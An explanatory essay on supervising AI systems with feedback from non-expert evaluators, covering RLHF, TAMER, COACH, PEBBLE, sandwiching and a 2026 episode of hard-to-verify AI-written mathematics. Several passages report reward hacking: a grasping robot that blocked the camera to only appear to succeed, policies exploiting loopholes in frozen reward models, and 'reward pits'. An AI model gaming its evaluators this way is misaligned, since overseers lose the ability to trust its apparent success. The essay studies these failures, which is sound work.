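# Supervising AI systems with feedback from people who are not experts

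## What is the problem, and in what sense are the evaluators not experts?

Many AI systems learn what to do from human judgement. A person, called an evaluator, says whether the system's output was good, or which of two outputs was better, and developers adjust the system to produce outputs that evaluators would rate more highly. Developers use this method because most of what people want from such a system, such as a helpful answer or a tidy room, can't be defined by a formula. Many evaluators have never studied machine learning, the building of programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Some also know little about the subject they are judging.

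Human feedback costs money, and training takes far more judgements than anyone can afford to buy one at a time. The evaluator may also be wrong, and the risk grows as AI systems take on work that the evaluator could not do. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for both problems, although a method can solve one without reducing the other.

### From an opinion to a training signal

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains several problems using one fictional robot that cleans an office. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what its sensors show. In modern systems, that rule is usually a large neural network. A reward is a number that scores how well the robot is doing. In reinforcement learning, the robot acts and receives rewards, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the policy towards actions that led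 to more reward.

What the robot learns then depends on where its score comes from. Visible dirt on the floor is easy to measure, but a robot that sweeps the mess under the rug gets full marks. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the owner cares about something closer to how happy a user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours, but nobody will spend that long on every practice run.

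In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made an older idea work on much harder tasks. A person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better clip in each pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from those picks to predict which behaviour a person would prefer, and its score serves as the reward. The person needs to judge only a sample of the behaviour, because the reward model scores all of it. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. With a chatbot, the policy is the language model, and the evaluator compares two written answers instead of two clips.

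The policy in this arrangement trains on a prediction of what the evaluator would say, rather than on what the evaluator wanted. If people who judge the office from photographs prefer rooms that look clean, the reward model will give high scores to rooms that look clean, even if there is dirt under the rug.

### Not expert in what?

Christiano and colleagues used evaluators who were not experts in machine learning. They set four requirements for a training algorithm, one of which was that "non-expert users" should be able to teach the system. Their contractors read a description of one or two sentences for each task and then compared clips of Atari games and simulated robots. The contractors did not understand the algorithm that learned from their answers, and they hardly needed to, because a person who has never heard of a neural network can see which of two cars stayed on the road. The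 two clips in a pair generally began from different situations, so a preference could reflect a better move or just a better starting position, but the algorithm could still learn from these comparisons.

Ignorance of the subject is a more serious problem. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) borrowed an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which people who are not clinicians try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. The model has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, but also a lot of outdated or debunked research and uninformed social media posts. A layperson who compares two fluent answers about chest pain has no good way to tell which answer drew on which material, however slowly they read.

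Sometimes, though, evaluators lack only the time to read carefully. In one experiment, Bowman and colleagues asked people questions about a short story of about 5,000 words and gave them five minutes, though the story would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. A college-educated reader fluent in English should be able to answer the questions. Other evaluators lack access to the material. Someone who judges a summary without the book, for example, could often judge it well with the book. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists weather forecasts among the outputs that are hard to evaluate. In that case, the evidence needed to judge the forecast does not exist yet.

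*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for people who oversee AI systems already in use, such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses made with an AI tool. It classes knowledge and skills as human factors, and available time and resources as organisational factors. A lack of expertise and a lack of time need different remedies. A hospital can give a radiologist more time per scan, but extra time would not give a receptionist the expertise to audit the diagnoses.

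Some ignorance of a subject comes from a lack of time, since a layperson could study medicine given enough years. But more time would not remove all of it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that people can still give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time.

### Two meanings of "scalable"

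Amodei and colleagues introduced the phrase "scalable oversight" for cases where designers know the right objective, or can at least consult a person about a given case, but find it impractical to do so often. In their example, a robot should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. Asking the people in the office whether they had lost anything would be a good check, but the robot cannot ask about every object it picks up. In this version of the problem, somebody has the right answer but can't be consulted every time.

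Six years later Bowman and colleagues defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Spending more money on evaluators may not help with such systems, because no available evaluator has the answer. Few such systems existed to study, so the researchers used a stand-in called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed in 2021 and nobody had yet tried. In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts grade the result afterwards.

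The literature still uses both meanings. *AI Alignment* treats them as two practical challenges under one heading, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes the two definitions one after the other. In practice, a method can address one challenge without addressing the other. A reward model extends a small number of human judgements to an enormous number of cases, but it also carries over the mistakes in those judgements. A committee of specialists that spent a week on each answer might judge the answers correctly, but it would work too slowly for a developer to train a system on its judgements.

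*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, considers the cost problem separately by assuming that people can establish, with help from AI, whether any given action of a system is acceptable. Even then, checking every action in training would cost too much, and checking every action in deployment would cost even more. The plan therefore proposes leaving most of the judging to cheaper AI judges, including reward models. According to the plan, these judges will be less accurate than the expensive oversight and will typically be weaker than the systems they judge. Reducing the cost therefore means giving up some accuracy, so the two problems trade off against each other in practice even though they are defined separately.

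*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds progress in limited scenarios on accuracy beyond the evaluator's competence, but no documented case of a leading laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. Laboratories do not document everything they do, so some may be using them.

### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that do not

Random errors, such as a slip of the finger or a moment of inattention, differ from one evaluator to the next. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming a 10% chance that a person answered at random. The standard way to reduce these errors is to combine several evaluators' judgments. If each evaluator picks the worse of two answers 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of nine evaluators picks it only about 2% of the time.

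Systematic error is a mistake that evaluators share. Suppose instead that the worse answer repeats a popular medical myth and each evaluator has an 80% chance of preferring it. The same vote of nine now picks the worse answer about 98% of the time, and hiring more evaluators like them raises that figure.

Training makes this worse, because a reward model fitted to those votes learns the myth as though it were a preference, and the policy is then rewarded for repeating it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that human feedback on advanced systems will typically be "biased in unknown ways". It matters that the bias is unknown, because a developer who knew which way the evaluators leaned could correct for it.

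Haste corresponds only roughly to random error, and ignorance to systematic error. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* draws a similar distinction when it counts simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and the inability to evaluate difficult tasks as fundamental. But hurried people may all use the same shortcut, such as trusting the longer answer, and then their errors no longer cancel. The paper also notes that knowledge workers increasingly outsource their work to chatbots. If evaluators do that, and use the same chatbot, they could all make the same mistake, which voting would not catch.

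### Who the evaluators are

Several groups can supply the judgements. Contractors work for the developer or through a labelling firm. Crowdworkers sign up online and earn a fee for each task. Specialists, such as physicians or programmers, judge work in their own field. Users of a product press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, usually without instructions. The knowledge each group lacks depends on the question. For example, a user knows better than anyone what they wanted from an answer, but may not know whether it is true.

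Published experiments show how some evaluators were hired in the past. Christiano and colleagues used contractors in 2017. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, hired ten participants through a data-labelling startup, Surge AI, which handled qualification, training and payment. These experiments don't show how a large laboratory staffs the work now. Some of it seems to go to AI judges, since *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes delegation to them as a solution that "is gaining traction rapidly".

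### When the specialists fall short too

Specialists could replace evaluators who don't know the subject, but there may not be enough of them. This is a problem even in research mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong and the world's experts are easy to identify. OpenAI warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs "is hard to establish without expert review". In October there were far more proofs than the available reviewers could check.

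On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI had acknowledged that the level of verification varied and that proofs without a formal check might contain errors, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported.

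A formal check here means a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. A person then only has to check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. About 42% of the main results had such a version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, people have to check the steps themselves. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

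Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own specialty. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), and he said that acceptance by mathematicians would take time. Buzzard and his colleagues know the subject but lack the time to review the results. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, whereas expert review of a major result typically takes months or even years, according to IBTimes Australia.

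Other readers knew the subject but still could not follow the argument. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician wrote that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, had he received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". A specialist in one branch of mathematics who reads a manuscript from a distant branch is in much the same position as the layperson with the medical answer, though more practised at being sceptical.

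These mathematicians were reading publications, not training a model, but a developer who wanted to use human judgement as the reward for research mathematics would have to hire the same people to judge the same manuscripts. The early error count is weak evidence of how well they would do. Besides the three withdrawals, Infobae counted fourteen manuscripts that OpenAI revised, so people found something to fix in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, a little over 2%, within days. We can't infer from this how many errors remain.

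The mathematician who wrote in Information Age also put the question to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own released models. Its reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should circulate as a proof without a complete expert audit. Finding out whether the reply is right would take the same audit.

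## What must a training algorithm do if ordinary people are to teach it?

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training algorithm for everyday tasks such as getting a robot to clean a table, where people may be able to judge the result without expertise. The algorithm should work for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. It should also let non-expert users teach it, scale to large problems, and need little feedback from people.

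These requirements rule out most of the usual ways to specify a task. One is to write a reward function, a formula that turns a robot's sensor readings into a score. Non-experts can't write one because it takes programming and knowledge of the sensors. Specialists struggle too. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that there is no obvious formula for scrambling an egg. If the formula is only rough, the robot may again sweep the dirt under the rug.

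Another way is to demonstrate the task, for example by steering the robot with a remote control while it records each action. That works only if the teacher can do the task. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave the example of flying a simulated helicopter, which takes expertise, and noted that many robots have more moving parts than a simple controller can handle. Judging how well a task was done is often easier than doing it. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compared the human teacher to a sports coach, who typically can't perform as well as a professional athlete but can still give useful feedback.

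The algorithm must scale to complex tasks, so it cannot depend on a designer picking out by hand the few quantities that matter. A designer can do this for a toy car in a valley, where position and speed describe everything, but not for the changing picture on a video game screen. The algorithm must also use human feedback sparingly, which rules out the most direct use of a human judge, having a person score every step.

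### The feedback budget

The 2017 experiments show how impractical that is. Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari player for 50 million time steps, at 15 steps per second of play, which is about 926 hours, or nearly 39 days without a break. Paying one person the US minimum wage to watch it all would cost about $6,700 per game. Scoring each step separately, even at one second per step, would take almost 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work.

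The human evaluators made 5,500 comparisons per game, which took about five hours. Each comparison showed two 1.7-second clips, so the evaluators saw a little over five hours of footage, about 0.6% of the play. The reward model had to score the rest. Earlier systems had mostly dealt with tasks small enough to avoid this problem.

### Teaching with two keys

Knox and Stone designed their system, TAMER, for people who can watch a program, judge it and press a button. The person giving feedback, called the trainer, has one key for praise and one for blame. TAMER uses the key presses to fit a model that predicts how much praise each possible action would get in the current situation, and takes the action with the highest prediction. If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays as it is, because the trainer may have looked away or left. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so in fast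 tasks TAMER spreads the credit for a key press over several recent actions.

TAMER doesn't plan ahead. An ordinary reinforcement learner has to work out which of many earlier actions led to a delayed reward. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer has already done this work. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land badly knows it will cause trouble later and can press the blame key at once.

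Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and nineteen trained it to drive a simulated car out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task couldn't program, and the researchers told none of them how the algorithm worked. By the third game, TAMER cleared about 66 lines of Tetris on average, while the learning programs it was compared with cleared five or fewer. In the car task, the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the fifteen with one, or slightly better. Four people is a small sample, but their results don't suggest that teaching TAMER requires technical knowledge.

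The programs taught with TAMER soon stopped improving at Tetris, however. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the program to play any better. The best program that practised without a teacher cleared more than 580,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. So TAMER was easy to teach and needed little feedback, but it had no way to keep improving through practice once the trainer stopped giving feedback.

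### Rankings from simulated experts

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) asked much less of the evaluator. It was motivated by robot swarms, where an engineer may know what the whole swarm should do but be unable to write a reward for a single robot or show it how to behave. The program shows the evaluator one complete run, and the evaluator says whether it was better than the best run so far. The program then narrows down which preferences could explain all the answers it has received. To choose the next run, it estimates which one would improve most on the current best, given those possible preferences.

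After about 15 rankings, the program matched a method that had started with a full demonstration from an expert. But the rankings came from a fixed rule rather than a person, and the researchers tested only two small problems, the car in the valley and drug dosing for a simulated cancer patient. Whole runs also take a long time to watch. Christiano and colleagues reported that, because their clips were short, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

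The idea of comparing short clips came from another 2012 paper, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They used pairs of clips that began from the same situation, so the evaluator had to compare only what happened next. They assumed that the evaluator had a target behaviour in mind and would usually prefer the clip closer to it, but would make more mistakes when the two clips were about equally close. Their program used this assumption to choose informative pairs. In the car task, it learned as much from 50 well-chosen comparisons as from more than 500 random ones.

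This evaluator was also a computer program, and the researchers had designed the target behaviours by hand. The method needed a simulator that could restart from any situation, which is rarely possible with a real robot. Both papers showed that comparisons can provide enough information to teach a small task, but they could not show whether lay people would give usable answers.

### How people give praise

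Real people don't give rewards by a fixed rule. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that people training a simulated robot used the reward signal both to comment on what the robot had just done and to steer what it would do next. A trainer might praise the robot for facing a bag of flour, hoping that it will pick the bag up. An ordinary reinforcement learner would credit that praise to the turn it had just made. When the researchers changed the robot so it could also take guidance, it learned better on several measures.

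Trainers in this line of research also gave more praise than blame. That causes trouble because a reinforcement learner tries to collect as much total reward as it can. Suppose a trainer gives a virtual dog one point for every step towards a goal and ignores the steps away from it. A dog that paces back and forth forever will outscore one that walks straight to the goal and finishes. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers who had treated human feedback as an ordinary reward had often run into such "positive reward cycles".

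MacGlashan and colleagues then tested whether people give the same feedback for the same action. Crowdworkers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing a patch of green. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, the bad dog walked straight across the green, the alright dog took a safe detour, and the good dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the same safe detour as the alright dog.

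The crowdworkers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The first step of that last detour received an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −10.8 if it had been good, and −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour. Individual ratings varied widely, but the step was rated significantly higher after bad behaviour than in either other case. Trainers in earlier studies had given less feedback as training went on, perhaps only because they were tired. Tiredness can't explain this difference, because everyone rated the step at the same point in the session.

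### Why feedback is not a fixed reward

MacGlashan and colleagues argued that this kind of feedback measures improvement. They modelled it with a standard quantity in reinforcement learning called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose, as a made-up example, that crossing the green is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest safe route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 − 0 = 6 for a dog that usually crosses the green, but 6 − 10 = −4 for a dog that usually takes the shortest safe route.

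The advantage is 0 for a dog that always takes the detour, yet the crowdworkers gave that dog clearly negative ratings. Perhaps they were punishing it for failing to improve. The advantage describes human feedback better than a fixed reward does, but still only roughly.

A fixed reward function would give the detour the same score every time, whatever the dog usually did. An algorithm that assumes such a function can go wrong even when the trainer is consistent and means well. The trainer praises an action less as the learner masters it, and the algorithm may treat the fading praise as evidence that the action has become worse.

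MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward near a cylinder. When they put both objects in front of it, the robot correctly stayed still. They gave it one more reward for staying, and it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered TAMER's estimate for staying below its estimate for driving.

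With their own algorithm, COACH, praise makes the robot more likely to repeat what it has just done, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. COACH doesn't try to predict the feedback, so a trainer can praise a clumsy first attempt and punish the same clumsiness later. One of the paper's co-authors used it to teach the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. This doesn't show that a lay person could do the same.

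MacGlashan and colleagues also argued mathematically that COACH would settle on a policy that no small change could improve, provided that the feedback equalled the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH could behave sub-optimally with this type of feedback and two others, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

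*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later made COACH less dependent on hand-built descriptions of what the robot sees by extending it to learn from raw images in the game Minecraft. But as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, COACH learns only while a person is giving feedback, which is fine for a two-minute lesson but not for 926 hours of Atari.

Comparisons remove much of the problem of shifting standards. In the dog example, the shortest route beats the detour by 4 points whichever route the dog usually takes, because V(s) is the same for both and cancels when one advantage is subtracted from the other. V(s) cancels less exactly when two clips start from different situations, as they generally did in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. Even so, they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent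 scores. The policy can also keep learning from the reward model after the evaluator stops giving feedback, which it can't do under COACH.

### When people don't know good behaviour when they see it

The coach in the analogy can't match the athlete but knows the sport very well. Akrour and colleagues likewise described their evaluator as knowledgeable, and Wilson and colleagues wrote of an expert. Christiano and colleagues wanted people without this background to judge behaviour they couldn't produce themselves. This was reasonable for Atari, since contractors were instructed to play each game for five minutes before judging it, which is long enough to learn what most of these games are about.

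Even then it didn't always work. With feedback from real people, the program never learned to beat the first level of *Qbert*, a game in which the player hops between blocks to change their colour. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge. Wilson and colleagues also found that randomly chosen pairs of clips often showed nearly identical behaviour, which made them hard to rank.

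Longer or better-chosen clips might fix those problems, but they won't help if the evaluator doesn't know what good behaviour looks like. Knox and Stone noted that TAMER would need some other way to explore if there were useful actions the trainer didn't know about. They also left for future work tasks where the behaviour is sometimes hidden or the results come late. Yet they cited financial investment as one of the uses that motivated this research. Someone who knows nothing about finance can watch a program buy shares and not know whether to press the praise key or the blame key.

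The simulated cancer patient in *APRIL* raises the same difficulty. The rule that stood in for the expert added the tumour size and the treatment's toxicity after twelve months, and preferred the lower total. A person ranking real treatments would have to wait a year for those results, or know enough medicine to predict them. They would also have to decide how much toxicity to accept for a smaller tumour.

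Christiano and colleagues gave their evaluators a "can't tell" button and discarded any comparison where someone pressed it. This works when people realise that they can't judge. But the standard reward for the simulated robots also penalised large torques, the turning forces in the joints, and the researchers removed that penalty from the tasks because evaluators couldn't see torques on video. If one of two running robots had been straining its joints, an evaluator would have had no reason to press "can't tell".

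## How does learning from comparisons of short clips work, and what did it achieve?

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model at the same time, without giving either network the task's real reward. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen, because a network could have learned the goal from it.

### Three processes at once

In the first process, the policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning program adjusts it towards behaviour the reward model scores highly. The second process takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person to compare. The third adjusts the reward model to fit the person's answers. All three run at the same time, so the reward model keeps changing while the policy trains on it.

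The evaluator uses the arrow keys to answer that the left clip is better, the right clip is better, the two are tied, or they can't tell. The program records a tie as half a vote for each clip. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per pair.

The researchers told contractors to "select the one in which better things happen" and to ignore how the player had got into its situation. They also defined "better". For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the main criterion was that the robot's centre should move to the right, and its height decided near-ties. So the contractors mostly applied a rule the researchers had already written down. These experiments tested whether lay people can pass on a goal that someone has explained to them, which is easier than working out for themselves what good behaviour looks like.

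### From choices to scores

The reward model scores single steps, but the evaluator only says which clip was better. To connect the two, the algorithm adds up the step scores in each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, it assumes that the evaluator will prefer the first clip with probability

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is e² / (e² + e¹), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same answer, because only the gap matters. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. A gap of 1 in predicted reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

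The training program then compares these predictions with people's choices. For each comparison, it computes a loss, which is −ln of the probability the reward model gave to the evaluator's answer. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the evaluator picks clip 1 and 1.31 for clip 2. The program adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. After a vote for clip 2, it moves clip 1's total down and clip 2's total up. After a tie, it moves the two totals closer together.

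People judge whole clips, so the reward model has to infer which moments mattered. In *BeamRider*, a shooting game, clips in which the player hits an enemy ship will usually be preferred, whatever else happens. The easiest way to predict those preferences is to give a high score to the steps where a ship gets hit. This only works because the same network scores every step in every clip. Even then, as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, comparisons between clips don't determine a unique score for each step. A clip's total score of 2 could come from one step worth 2 or from 25 steps worth 0.08 each.

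### Why assume that people sometimes answer at random?

The formula allows for mistakes when two clips are about equally good, but makes them nearly impossible on easy pairs. If the totals differ by 10, it gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of winning. People press the wrong key more often than that, however obvious the answer is.

This is why Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers go to each clip, so the 0.73 in the example barely changes, becoming 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 0.71. But for the pair with a gap of 10, one mistaken label produces a loss of about 10 without this assumption and about 3 with it. Without the assumption, training could reduce that large loss only by narrowing a correct gap.

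The 10% is the same for every evaluator and every pair, though later methods let it vary. It also doesn't correct for mistakes that most evaluators share.

### Choosing what to ask

A few hundred comparisons are so little data that a neural network can memorise them. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the comparisons from each reward model's training and tested its predictions on them. They also trained three reward models instead of one, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and used the average of their rescaled outputs as the policy's reward.

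The researchers also used the three models to choose which questions to ask people. The program drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict the winner, and sent people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. If the models gave the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, a human answer would show that at least one of them was badly wrong. If all three gave it a 70% chance, the answer would probably be less informative.

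The timing of the questions mattered too. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. The program then asked questions less often as training went on. This gave the policy a usable reward from the start but left some human time to judge behaviour that appeared only later.

### Results on robots and games

To measure how much human error hurt performance, the researchers also trained policies on synthetic labels. A program produced these labels without error by checking which clip had earned more of the task's real reward. The researchers trained ordinary reinforcement learners directly on that reward as well.

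The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks, such as running or balancing a pole. With 700 synthetic labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all of them. With 1,400 it did slightly better, perhaps because the reward model assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes learning easier. Labels from people ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The researchers had told evaluators to prefer clips in which Ant was standing upright, and this helped it learn more than the similar bonus in the official reward did.

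The seven Atari games were harder. In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning or come close. In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, the method improved a lot but never matched it. With 5,500 human labels, the method usually did as well as with the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Its results were often similar to those with 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human labels may have been less effective because people made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, and contractors worked at uneven rates, so that too many labels described the same stretch of play.

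*Qbert* was the clear failure with human labels, but on *Enduro* they produced a better policy than the game's own score did. In this racing game, a player who moves at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so an untrained policy gets almost no points to learn from. The evaluators rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The resulting policy did about as well as one trained on the score with a different algorithm, so the human labels made up for a weakness in one algorithm rather than achieving better play than the score could.

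In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) repeated the approach on nine games with a different learning algorithm, and started each policy off with recordings of an expert player. The contractors who labeled the clips had no experience with reinforcement learning. Human labels beat synthetic ones only in *BeamRider*, did about as well in most of the other games, and did clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

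Ibarz and colleagues examined the labels and found that the evaluator preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The evaluator meant this as encouragement, but it created "reward pits", where the policy could collect predicted reward by repeating some useless behaviour. The evaluators in *Enduro* had also rewarded progress instead of results, and it worked in that game. It is hard to predict whether rewarding progress will help or backfire, especially for a contractor who doesn't know how the algorithm uses the answers.

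### What happened when the researchers removed parts

Christiano and colleagues then removed one component at a time and retrained, using synthetic labels so that they could run each version several times.

When people gave all their feedback at the start instead of throughout training, the resulting policy in *Pong* sometimes avoided losing points but didn't try to win them. It kept the ball in play in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play, from which it had learned only part of the goal. Once the policy was good enough to do things that were not in that early play, people were no longer giving feedback to correct the reward model.

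A better reward model doesn't remove this problem. Ibarz and colleagues took the finished reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new policies on them from scratch. In three of the nine games, the new policies did much worse than the originals because they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. Policies trained alongside an evaluator also found some loopholes, but soon dropped them because the behaviour appeared in the clips and the evaluator marked it down. In both experiments, continued feedback helped only because the evaluator could see that the behaviour was bad.

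Clips worked much better than single frames on the robot tasks. People needed time to understand what they were looking at, so a very short clip took almost as long to judge as a slightly longer one. The researchers chose the shortest clip length beyond which judging time grew in proportion to length.

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons lose too much information. They trained the reward model to predict the exact total reward of each clip, which no human could provide. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

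Choosing the pairs carefully mattered less than one might expect. On some tasks, picking pairs at random worked better than picking those on which the reward models disagreed. Ibarz and colleagues also found no benefit from selecting by disagreement and went back to random pairs, partly because running several reward models slowed training. The models may disagree about a pair because it is confusing, and a confusing pair is also hard for a person to judge.

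### Backflips, and who taught them

The games and robot tasks already had a reward that the researchers could check against, so nobody needed human feedback to solve them. Christiano and colleagues therefore also taught some behaviours that had no such reward. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. About 1,300 comparisons taught a car in *Enduro* to keep level with other cars instead of passing them.

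OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, but the formula produced a much less elegant backflip than the human feedback did. The robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience during the hour or less that a person spent judging clips.

These are the method's most impressive results, but they don't tell us much about non-experts. DeepMind (2017) said that half an hour of feedback "from a non-expert" was sometimes enough, and gave backflips as an example of what such feedback could teach. But according to the paper, its authors judged the clips for all three new behaviours. An author also stood in for the contractors on two of the eight standard robot tasks because time was short. A lay person can probably recognise a good backflip, so I wouldn't expect a contractor to fail at this,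 but the experiment didn't test it.

The comparison between human and synthetic labels is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers averaged three to five runs for each synthetic result but had only one run per task with human labels. Reinforcement learning results often vary noticeably between random starts, so a small gap in either direction could be due to chance. The large differences, such as those in *Qbert* and *Enduro*, are harder to attribute to chance, though each still relies on a single run with human labels.

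OpenAI's announcement also described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. They could do this because they knew what the evaluators were getting wrong.

### How much did it cost?

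Christiano and colleagues estimated that the five hours of labelling for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of training on a rented machine cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit, because computing already cost nearly as much as labelling. Halving the labels would have saved about $18 out of a total of $61.

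That sum leaves out the time researchers spent writing instructions and managing contractors. The cost also depends on the task. Five hours of minimum-wage work was enough because Atari games are simple and anybody can judge them after a few minutes of practice. Five hours of a cardiologist's time would cost far more than $36, and reading a long medical answer takes more than three to five seconds. For tasks like these, the number of comparisons the method needs still matters.

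### Getting by with fewer comparisons

Researchers kept trying to reduce the number of comparisons needed, including in robotics. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) made two main changes to the 2017 method.

The first was to let the robot explore before anyone gave it feedback. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person comparing two clips of twitching can't give useful feedback. PEBBLE therefore starts by rewarding the robot for reaching situations unlike those it has already been in. By the time a person sees the first clips, the robot is doing a wider variety of things, so the person's answers carry more information.

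The second change was to reuse old experience. The 2017 algorithm learned only from recent behaviour, because changes to the reward model made old scores out of date. PEBBLE keeps the old behaviour and rescores all of it every time the reward model changes. The policy can then learn from the same experience many times without anyone having to watch anything new.

With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE did as well on three walking and running tasks as the same learning algorithm did with the real reward. A version of the 2017 method, given at least as many comparisons, couldn't match its own learning algorithm trained with the real reward. Lee and colleagues also taught Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. In another test, a two-legged robot had learned to earn the maximum score from the official reward by walking on one leg. Lee and colleagues used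 200 human comparisons to get it to walk on both.

Lee and colleagues hoped that PEBBLE would help lay people teach robots, but they didn't test this. A computer program made the comparisons in the benchmark tests, and the authors did the training in the experiments with human trainers. Choosing questions by uncertainty again gave mixed results, helping on a difficult task with a four-legged robot but making no difference on easier tasks.

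### From clips to text

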